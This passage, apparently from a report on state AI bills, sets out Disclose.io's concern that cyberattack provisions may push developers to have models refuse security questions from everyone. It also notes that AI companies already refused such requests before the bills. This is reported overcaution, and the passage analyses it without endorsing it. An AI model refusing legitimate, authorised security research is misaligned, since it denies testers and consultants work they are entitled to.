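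Disclose.io sees an indirect danger in the bills. They require large developers to plan for catastrophic cyberattacks, and a nervous developer may respond by having its model refuse security questions from everyone. Bills in Michigan and Illinois count any attack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model", without distinguishing a criminal from a tester hired by the owner. The California group of laws covers only models that act without meaningful human oversight, though that could still describe an automated scanner on an authorised job. The thresholds of 50 or 100 casualties or $1 billion far exceed the harm an ordinary test could cause. Disclose.io accepts this and presents the effect on researchers as an inference. It also acknowledges that AI companies were refusing such requests before legislators wrote any of the bills.

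Connecticut has the best wording of the ten. Its law defines a cyberattack as access "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization", so a test that the system's owner has approved is not an attack. This helps a consultant whom the email company has hired, but not an outsider whose permission comes from the policy that the company wrote and will interpret after she appeals its verdict.
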